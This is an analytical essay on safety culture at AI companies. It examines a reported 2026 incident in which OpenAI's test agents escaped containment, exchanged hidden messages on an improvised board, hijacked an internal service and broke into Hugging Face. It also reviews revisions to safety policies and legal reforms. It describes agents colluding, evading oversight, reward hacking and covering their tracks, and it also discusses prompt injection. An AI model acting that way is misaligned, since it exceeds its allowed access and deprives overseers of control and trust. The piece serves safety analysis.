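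A clean record cannot settle the argument, because by the 3/*n* rule of thumb, forty years without an accidental nuclear war are compatible with a risk of up to about 7.5% a year. The case studies cannot settle it either, because both sides chose their cases. The Berkeley team picked organisations with good reputations and did not check whether less successful navies or power plants had the same habits. Sagan chose a demanding test for his own side, but he searched the files for near misses, and any organisation that handles thousands of weapons for decades will have some. National Academies Press states that valid conclusions about a whole population require a random sample. Tucker and Singer had a random sample of hospitals, but neither side in this debate had a random sample of organisations.

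### Tested, plausible or customary

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is, which is a different matter from how much good they do.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive visits | Two randomised trials | Tested, with no average benefit |
| Crew resource management | Evaluations of trained crews | Tested for behaviour, unproven for accidents |
| Confidential reporting | Particular hazards that somebody fixed after a report | Plausible |
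| Technical authority and separate investigators | Case histories, with no comparison group | Plausible, and exposed to budget cuts |
| High-reliability habits | Observation of chosen organisations | Plausible |
| Stop-work authority | Written policy, with little on how often people use it | Customary |

Crew training has the strongest case for adoption because it at least changes what people do when a senior colleague is wrong. The case for executive visits depends on giving a named executive the money and the duty to fix the problems found, and no trial has yet randomly assigned that arrangement. A fairly inexpensive trial could raise the ranking of stop-work authority. A company with many similar sites could run regular drills at a randomly chosen half of them, each with a staged hazard and a hurried supervisor, and later compare how often workers in the two groups stopped jobs that really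 were unsafe.

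## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are systems that work through long tasks on their own. The agents went beyond the limits of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble at least three times in the previous seven weeks, which raises the same questions investigators asked at NASA and BP about who knew what and what they did about it.

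There is less evidence for this case than for those, because no public commission has reported. Most of the timeline comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, five weeks after it had acknowledged its agents' role. A company has reason to understate its own failures, but the passages most relevant here are admissions, which it has little reason to invent.

### What staff saw before the break-in

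OpenAI intended most of the agents to work separately, and many had no permission to use the internet. In May, during training, some began leaving messages for one another on an internal software service, and some got online. OpenAI calls the collection of messages an improvised message board.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team, which OpenAI does not name | Message-board activity and disallowed internet access | No recorded escalation |
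| 27 June | On-call responders | A security alert, which they traced to a hacking test and the message board | They advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had taken control of the internal service | They took it offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Incident responders | Another security alert from the same kind of test | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

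The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July.

OpenAI's report covers the May observation in one sentence. Le Fil IA's *Le piratage de Hugging Face pourrait révéler des problèmes culturels chez OpenAI* (2026), a French summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, adds that the team chose to continue the training run rather than restart it. If so, continuing was a deliberate decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company "knew in late May", but the evidence shows only that one team knew.

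The responders on 27 June linked the alert to a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and recognised that agents were using the internal service to exchange messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff "determined" that the test could continue. OpenAI's own wording is that they "advised" this, which suggests that someone else made the final decision, though the report does not name that person.

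The staff on duty on 27 June also missed that agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before. According to OpenAI, its staff found evidence of this only on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had knocked the service out.

The response in July was much stronger. Within about a day, staff shut down the compromised service, removed a shared login from new work, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and told the software's developer about the flaw. Yet OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time".

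An earlier account is hard to reconcile with this one. Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk by OpenAI staff on 5 August, wrote that the company discovered the messages in early July and then revoked the agents' ability to post them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published on the same day as the technical report, describes clearing the board as only a side effect of the rebuild. Both accounts could be true if some responders knew about the messages and their leaders did not. The speakers in August may instead have described staff as understanding at the time what they worked out only later.

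OpenAI learned of the break-in partly through Hugging Face, which announced an intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff linked the intrusion to the agents when they found stolen Hugging Face login details among files the agents had left behind. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, told a conference that staff had not realised the agents had escaped a second time until Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

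### Whether a standard slipped

On 27 June staff examined an anomaly and let it pass, which is how Vaughan's cycle begins. But OpenAI's account does not show that the on-call staff knew what the other team had seen in May, or that anyone in July relied on the June decision. Without a precedent passing from one group to the next, these are separate misjudgements. The response on 5 July was also stricter than the previous one, whereas normalisation of deviance would make responses more lenient. However, staff were reacting to a hijacked service, not to the messages.

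A rule banned unapproved internet access, but in late May a team apparently saw agents break it and did not get the work stopped. Deciding when to stop a test is harder, and OpenAI may have had no clear standard for it that could erode. It has since started to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate and who can halt a run. A missing rule can do as much harm as an eroded one, but unlike with the O-rings, there is no series of earlier limits to trace.

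Normalisation could also have worked through the categories that staff used to classify model behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by looking up the answers. OpenAI describes this as a long-standing problem in all leading models and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. Most cases involve public websites or old versions of code, and OpenAI says it sometimes wants an agent to take a shortcut. In May, a researcher who saw an agent searching online for a missing file could easily have classed it as routine reward hacking.

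The responders in June also had an innocent explanation for the alert, because the activity that looked like hacking came from a test of hacking. NASA's engineers had similarly come to regard foam strikes as a known maintenance problem.

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its records and found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. If staff had known of this trend, they might not have treated the episode as a familiar problem. However, OpenAI found the trend using monitoring methods it had improved with knowledge of the incident, so staff might not have been able to detect it in June even if they had looked.

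How bad the June decision was depends on how many alerts OpenAI's hacking tests usually set off, which the company has not published. If the tests set off 200 alerts a month and one of them signalled a real escape, staff who let every test continue would be right 99.5% of the time, and each correct call would make the next one feel safer. If there were only two or three alerts a month, letting a test continue after an alert would be much harder to defend. In either case, knowing that a break-in followed makes the decision look reckless, an effect called outcome bias.

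OpenAI created one of the weaknesses deliberately when it turned off some of the safeguards used in its products during these tests, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. That is a reasonable way to run a test if the models are securely contained, and a gradual decline in standards isn't needed to explain it.

The lack of monitoring is harder to explain. OpenAI already used software to read many models' written reasoning during training and to monitor most of its staff's use of coding agents, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The system that existed in July would probably have given less warning, since OpenAI has since had the incident to learn from.

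### Where the information stopped

An internal team saw the messages in May, but the people who handled security incidents apparently did not hear about them. The observation seems to have been lost between teams, so flattening the hierarchy would not have helped much.

The June observation is better evidence for executive distance. On-call responders identified the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders in charge of incident response either did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. The responders' job suggests that they worked for those leaders. If so, the information was lost on its way up a single chain of command. This is an inference, because OpenAI's account does not include an organisation chart.

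The company's phrase "not apparent" could mean several things. The leaders may never have received a report of the June alert, or they may have received a summary that left out the message board. They may also have read about the board without understanding what it meant, which would be a gap in knowledge rather than reporting. According to WIRED, Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, posted on X in August that "we weren't aware" of the agents' hidden messages at the time. When WIRED asked why staff who knew had not told him and other executives, a spokesperson repeated that early signals could have prompted a faster response.

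Two lost warnings are a small sample. If each had an independent 70% chance of reaching the leaders by 5 July, both would fail to arrive 9% of the time, so a company with fairly good channels could have lost both through bad luck. Investigators also searched for these two signals because they knew about the break-in. A report on a break-in would not include warnings that reached the right person and led somebody to stop a test quietly.

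Weekend staffing might explain part of the delay. The 27 June alert came on a Saturday. The service failed late on Saturday 4 July, a public holiday in the United States, and staff opened the security incident the next day. WIRED notes that OpenAI did not explain why an alert about the outage came only on Sunday. A small weekend crew may be more likely to let a run continue and leave the rest for Monday, though the response on 19 July, also a Sunday, was much faster.

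There is less evidence that fear of speaking up explains what happened in June. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that until their dismissal, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". Two of them had worked on the investigation of the incident. They had no obvious reason to flatter the company that had fired them, but they were defending a culture they valued, and their experience as alignment researchers may reveal little about an on-call engineer's.

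The dismissals came after the break-in and cannot have caused it, but they could affect what staff report in future. The three former employees alleged that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company denies this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

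### A warning that did reach the top

Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no further security measures followed.

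The Times saw the messages, so they are better evidence of production pressure than a later recollection. They also count against executive distance as a complete explanation, because the executives had the information and gave a reason for continuing. In that respect they resemble the NASA headquarters officials briefed on the O-rings in 1985. The exchange does not prove amoral calculation, because the executives may have thought the monitoring was good enough.

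The two employees had identified a real weakness, since OpenAI later confirmed that its reasoning monitors did not run on the tests involved in the break-in. The role of the release schedule is less clear. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so its tests had no launch date to meet. A deadline for other models could still have mattered if it left the same people too busy to extend the monitoring, or if rushing had become normal for every test, but the emails do not establish either.

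*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) relays more of the Times story in Chinese. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Stuckey made many of the daily decisions about security, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. If that is right, the company's second-ranking executive helped make daily security decisions, yet the message board still went unnoticed at his level. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but accepted that the company needed to improve faster.

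Outside critics have gone further than this evidence allows. According to Le Fil IA's summary of the MIT Technology Review article, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that so many failures in a row point to a very weak or absent safety culture. That may be true, but a culture inferred from an accident is not independent evidence of what caused the accident. Staff surveys taken at OpenAI before July, like the one at Texas City two months before the explosion, would be much more useful.

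### Newness, poor security and separate teams

In its own explanation, OpenAI emphasises the incident's novelty, calling it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports a similar admission from the company's president. Novelty is a good explanation for why nobody designed the tests with a message board in mind, but a weaker one for what happened after 27 June, when staff had traced the activity to its source and described it correctly. WIRED also notes that OpenAI had spent years warning the public how fast models' cyber abilities were growing.

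Others see an ordinary security failure. WIRED writes that OpenAI neglected long-established ways of isolating a network. The Times found outside researchers who had discovered flaws exposing the company's internal messages and code, and who said OpenAI at first disregarded them. The agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about, which even a careful company might have missed. But they also relied on one login shared by many research jobs, and it is standard practice not to share logins this way.

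Poor security allowed the agents to get out, and missed warnings gave them longer to do it. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings, at least in its headline. WIRED reports that models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese start-up Moonshot were involved in similar episodes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the cases at Anthropic and Meta involved a contractor that had wrongly left internet access open. Agents can therefore escape without a run of missed warnings inside the company. Researchers would have to compare how long each company took to stop its agents after an employee first noticed something wrong to learn whether OpenAI was unusually slow.

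The division between security and alignment staff fits the timeline best. Security staff protect computers and networks, while alignment researchers study whether models do what people intend. On 5 July the security team saw a hijacked service and responded by removing logins, closing routes and rebuilding. An alignment researcher looking at the same evidence might have asked why agents from separate tests were helping one another, and whether they would start again once the service was back. The agents did start again, within about a day of the tests resuming.

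This is structural secrecy between teams, not between ranks. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. This explanation suits the company, since it attributes the failure to the arrangement of teams and leaves out individual decisions and deadlines. But the chronology independently supports it, because the July repairs addressed the security problem that staff had recognised but did not change the agents' behaviour.

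OpenAI's July response stopped at the immediate cause, as NASA's inquiries into Starliner's early test flights often did. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after opening the incident. It has not explained why it restarted them so soon or said who approved the restart.

### What the investigations left out

None of the published investigations examined management decisions in any depth. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that research AI risks, spent six days on site studying how the agents behaved and reasoned. Their findings are an independent check on that part of OpenAI's account, but they do not cover who told whom what in May and June. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings for OpenAI, working with the company's outside lawyers.

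OpenAI says its report concentrates on technical lessons. The table of key events at the end records individual actions by the agents to the minute, including several on 26 May and 26 June. The table omits the internal team's observation in late May and the alert of 27 June, which appear only in the main text. Le Fil IA reports that the AI researcher David Krueger had hoped for an analysis of the human factors, and that Kathleen Sutcliffe, an expert on organisational safety at Johns Hopkins University, was concerned that the company had not reflected publicly on its practices and culture.

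OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day it wrote that they "should have". The blog post's wording concedes that staff ought to have acted on what they knew, whereas the report's wording describes an opportunity visible in hindsight. Both documents state that OpenAI was still reviewing how its processes and working practices had shaped the response. That review would have to reconstruct the decisions of 27 June and 7 July to be of much use.

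Outsiders may get the records first. WIRED reports that attorneys general from 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve evidence and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. So far this is only one side's claim, like the shareholders' allegations against Boeing's directors.

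The on-call log for 27 June and its distribution list could settle much of the argument. The log should show why the responders let the test continue. If they wrote that agents often did this and it had never caused trouble, that would strongly support normalisation. The missing standard would be the better explanation if they wrote that they had found no rule requiring a halt. The distribution list would show whether the leaders had received the warning eight days before they needed it.

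## How far the lessons carry over to AI companies

A full record of what OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June would still describe only one company. Barkett and colleagues claim more broadly that the companies building the most advanced AI are structurally predisposed to drift towards failure. They argue by analogy, identifying four mechanisms in the histories of Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX, then looking for the same four in AI companies.

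### The four mechanisms

Production pressure is the easiest parallel to accept. A handful of companies compete to release the best model, and the United States and China treat the contest as a matter of national security. Barkett and colleagues add that the burden of proof has shifted to those who want to wait, as it did at NASA. They support this mostly with theoretical work on AI races, and there is at least one recent counterexample. In autumn 2026 OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026).

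Barkett and colleagues also see past success creating false assurance. When a model passes its tests and causes no trouble after release, people take this as proof that both the model and the tests are good, which makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next model. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes nearly the opposite. Its models know enough biology to pass most of its quick tests for dangerous knowledge, so the company wrote that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Slower studies were inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time those studies finished. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution and carried on. That may be unwise, but it is not false assurance, because the company acknowledged its doubt.

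The missed warnings at OpenAI are some evidence of structural secrecy, but only at one company. As evidence about the wider industry, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned and said their employers put products first. One of them, Jan Leike, co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI. He complained in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). His complaint is better evidence of production pressure than of structural secrecy, because he objected to what leaders wanted and did not say they had failed to hear him.

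The claim that independent oversight has eroded needs the most adjustment for AI companies. They write their own safety policies, run the tests and judge the results, much as Boeing's employees helped to certify Boeing's aircraft. Few outsiders can check this work, because people learn to evaluate advanced models mainly by building them. But "erosion" implies that oversight was once stronger. Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance embryonic, and outside checks have grown from almost nothing since 2023.

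Barkett and colleagues studied only organisations that failed, so their study cannot be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, even if all four mechanisms are at work. They accept much of this criticism, writing that "consistency is not proof", that the full evidence of normalisation exists only after a disaster, and that they have treated companies and states too similarly.

### A test that uses published safety policies

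Barkett and colleagues propose a test that can be used before a disaster happens, based on how AI companies revise their safety policies. Most leading companies publish such a policy, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards each one requires. Revisions that follow new safety findings would suggest that a company is learning, while normalisation would show up as revisions that follow competitors' moves, loosen the policy and add exceptions for competition.

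They have not yet run the test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good place to try it because Anthropic keeps a public log of changes, which listed eight versions by May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Longest gap between rounds of tests rises from three months to six | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help states build weapons of mass destruction | Stricter |
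| May 2025 | A security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | The implied promise to pause goes; regular public risk reports begin | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| March 2026 | Staff get more ways to report breaches of the policy | Stricter |
| April 2026 | A trust that helps to oversee the company may request outside review of risk reports | Stricter |

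The 2024 change resembles drift, although Anthropic gave a safety reason for it. Anthropic had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, judged that the lapse posed minimal risk, and then doubled the interval. Dekker's airline lengthened its maintenance intervals in similar steps. But Anthropic's staff had used the extra days to draw out more of the models' abilities, and the company feared that a tight deadline would lead to rushed tests that missed some. The same review found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out abilities, which gives the stated reason some support.

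The May 2025 change is harder to attribute to learning. It removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the threats that the standard had to cover. Anthropic first put the standard into force that same month, and may have discovered that it was unrealistic or may not have been ready to meet it. No particular competitor's move explains the change either.

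The largest revision came in February 2026. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped this promise and moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by describing a collective action problem: if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. The company also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that politicians had turned against regulation, and that it could not meet the highest security levels alone.

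The test gives a mixed result here. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a finding about safety testing. But Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a company statement quoted by Firstpost mentioned "heightened competition". Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one company pauses and the others overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore responding partly to a forecast about its competitors, and the test has no rule for how to count a forecast.

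A less noticed part of the same revision fits Vaughan's cycle more closely, because Anthropic raised a limit as the evidence approached it. On 10 February the company judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for fully automating a junior researcher's work, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, it replaced the threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In Anthropic's favour, it had already volunteered a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered some of the same ground.

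In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and that its promise to pause had always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's second version extended it to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception for competition grew with each revision, as Barkett and colleagues predict under normalisation. Williams and Freund still came to view the new policy fairly favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments.

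Under the new policy, Anthropic could publish a report that concludes the risk is unacceptably high and explains why the company is going ahead anyway. Such a report would resemble one of NASA's waivers, except that it would be public, so outsiders could object before anything went wrong.

OpenAI published its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed what the second version requires and what it merely allows in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with a dangerous capability. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the competitor.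 The clause is still a written adjustment for competition, which counts towards normalisation in the test, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered its safeguards.

Coggins and colleagues also found that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advice of its internal safety group or decide without it. Their conclusion that the framework guarantees nothing is too strong. They argue that it cannot demand anything because it is only a document, but that objection would apply to any voluntary policy. They also say, citing a May 2024 announcement, that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board committee that oversees these decisions, but he left the committee that September.

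The timing of a policy revision will rarely be enough to show whether a company was learning or following its competitors. If a company has four rivals that each release an important model at random, about every two months, a revision on any date has about a 60% chance of coming within two weeks after a rival's release. Competition can also make companies stricter. Anthropic's new policy commits it to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar.

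The test may also measure the wrong thing. If a company describes a danger, says that competitors leave it little choice and then relaxes a promise, it has seen the danger clearly, and the change is evidence of production pressure and deliberate choice. Normalisation is more likely to appear where a company repeatedly describes small lapses as posing minimal risk.

A company can also break its promises without revising them, and a study of revisions would not detect this. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team that Leike co-led. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team received only 1% or 2%.

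### What former employees say

Insiders can describe how far practice has moved from policy. David Robinson left OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years there, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 major launches. In October he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises his case against "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear.

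Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and the shelved Astra launch supports that reply.

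The trial and error Robinson describes differs from normalisation because it is a deliberate strategy, and a company that strengthens its safeguards after each failure is not explaining the failure away. The strategy stops being sensible when one failure could do lasting harm. Aviation and nuclear power developed many of their rules after accidents, but Robinson argues that AI companies could borrow those rules without repeating the accidents. He wrote that he had never met a colleague with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

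Other people have left for different reasons. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of human extinction (Afreen, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, left in February. He wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no specific reason for leaving (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). The same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026).

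Barkett and colleagues suggest that independent accounts would support the idea of normalisation if they agreed. Many accounts by former employees of AI companies share an unease about speed or commercial pressure, but few describe a particular standard and how it slipped. The accounts are also not fully independent, because some of these people worked together and most would have known what earlier leavers had said.

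Employees who resign and speak publicly are not a random sample of staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 think it reckless. Ten of the 50 resign and five publish their reasons, while 48 of the other 950 resign and one publishes. Five of the six people who publish will then call the company reckless, although 95% of its staff disagreed. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because critics who stay may keep quiet if they own shares or fear dismissal. An anonymous survey of all staff at each company, using the same questions, would be much better evidence.

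### Companies that use the models

Normalisation in Vaughan's sense may be easier to find among the companies that buy AI models. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quotes an argument by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about businesses' trust in the output of language models. The models do not reliably follow instructions, especially when someone is trying to mislead them. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and a model that reads them may obey. Yet companies increasingly let models act on text from such sources. This usually goes well, and companies become less cautious or drop human checks because, in Rehberger's words, "it worked last time".

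This is close to Vaughan's mechanism, but a clean record is even weaker evidence here than it was for the shuttle. Suppose an AI agent pays invoices that arrive by email and has processed 10,000 of them without a loss. By the rule of thumb, the risk per invoice is probably below 3 in 10,000. But if none of those emails contained an attack, the record is no evidence of how the agent would handle one. Unlike the cold weather that affected the shuttle, attackers can also wait until agents control more money.

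Rehberger is an expert describing what he has observed, but he doesn't count how many companies have dropped their checks or measure how quickly they did so. Some may have done so sensibly, for example by measuring an agent's error rate and removing human approval only for small, reversible payments. Willison, a programmer who has long worried about prompt injection, wonders whether anyone will care before an attack does serious economic harm. Researchers could look for a decline in human checks now by asking companies for their approval logs and plotting the monthly share of consequential actions that a person checked. The flight recorder at Bedford provided a similar record of the pilots' control checks.

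### Where the comparison with older industries breaks down

The shuttle's design standard allowed no damage to the O-rings, so Vaughan could measure each departure from it. AI companies have no mature standard of this kind. Barkett and colleagues argue that ordinary industry practice therefore becomes the standard, and that nobody notices when the practice is dangerous. This is plausible, but it makes normalisation very hard to observe except by comparing companies with their own promises. The evidence is also less clear, because researchers often cannot tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning, whereas engineers could measure an eroded O-ring.

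AI executives are often closer to the technical work than executives in other industries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a former AI researcher, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is an engineer. They can question a test result as BP's directors could not. But OceanGate's submersible failed even though its chief executive had designed it himself. Knowing how to build a system is also different from having experience of running it safely, which is what Robinson found missing.

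AI companies also discuss their risks in public far more than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this but add that safety commentary is part of some companies' commercial identity. In September 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board committee that has the final say on OpenAI's safety decisions, after writing that a catastrophic loss of control might be very near. Ignorance among company leaders is therefore a less convincing explanation for the industry's general risks than for a single missed alert.

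AI systems now do some of the monitoring, which has no close parallel in the older cases. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Fear of a boss won't stop such a monitor from reporting a problem, and its alerts don't have to pass through five managers. But people still decide which alerts deserve attention. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 records a day and staff can read only 200. They will probably make it less sensitive until it flags about 200, and if nothing bad follows, the new setting becomes normal without anyone signing a waiver. Anthropic's policy also warns that advanced models might manipulate the evidence used to judge them.

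In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a less alarming view of the recent failures. They regard the Hugging Face break-in as mainly a security failure that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented. Similar cases have since emerged. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through an old wiki and tried to upload malicious code to a software repository. Afreen reports that the company notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents.

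Kapoor and Narayanan take some encouragement from how early the trouble became visible. The agents covered their tracks badly and were far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. Much of the public seems to have seen the trouble as a disaster that almost happened, and in the near-miss experiments, seeing events that way made people more careful. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This supports Barkett and colleagues, because a company that leaves known protections unused probably lacks time or attention more than knowledge.

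### Reforms and legal duties

Several measures from 2025 and 2026 address causes that the older disasters made familiar.

| Measure | Cause it addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's central halt system | Slow response to a warning | In use |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Reversed burden of proof | In use |
| Anthropic's training delay | Production pressure | Under way, until January 2027 |
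| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research | Production pressure | Announced as an experiment |
| California's SB 53 | Warnings that stay inside the company or below the board | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act's duties for advanced models | Warnings that stay inside the company | In force since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's changes, including a central system that can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. According to 华尔街见闻, Robinson wrote that in a lapse after the July break-in, a monitor raised the alarm but two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training run. If people spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time. On 27 June the switch would have made no difference, because the on-call responders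 advised that the test did not need to stop.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. This puts the burden of proof back on those who want to proceed, as Barkett and colleagues recommend. They also want the people who can halt a model to be independent of those who want to release it, but OpenAI still judges its own safety case.

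In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas most of the companies and agencies in the older cases slowed down only after an accident. The effect on the overall danger may be small, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The company's leaders can also reverse the decision when competition increases.

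Companies cannot drop legal duties in the same way. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Those explanations would be useful data for the test that Barkett and colleagues propose. But Anthropic meets its duties under the law through a separate document, so the rule may not cover its better-known policy.

SB 53 also addresses executive distance. It protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. The company must update the person who made the report every month and share such reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. A warning therefore no longer depends on each manager passing it on, but it still depends on someone believing that there is a catastrophic danger to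 report, and the responders of 27 June apparently did not believe there was one.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code accompanying the Act allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the Act's timetable, EU whistleblower protections have covered violations of the Act since August 2026.

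California's duty to report incidents is narrower. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified under the provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The message board that staff noticed in May would have been even harder to fit into the definition. Aviation's confidential system, by contrast, accepts reports of hazards that have not yet hurt anyone.
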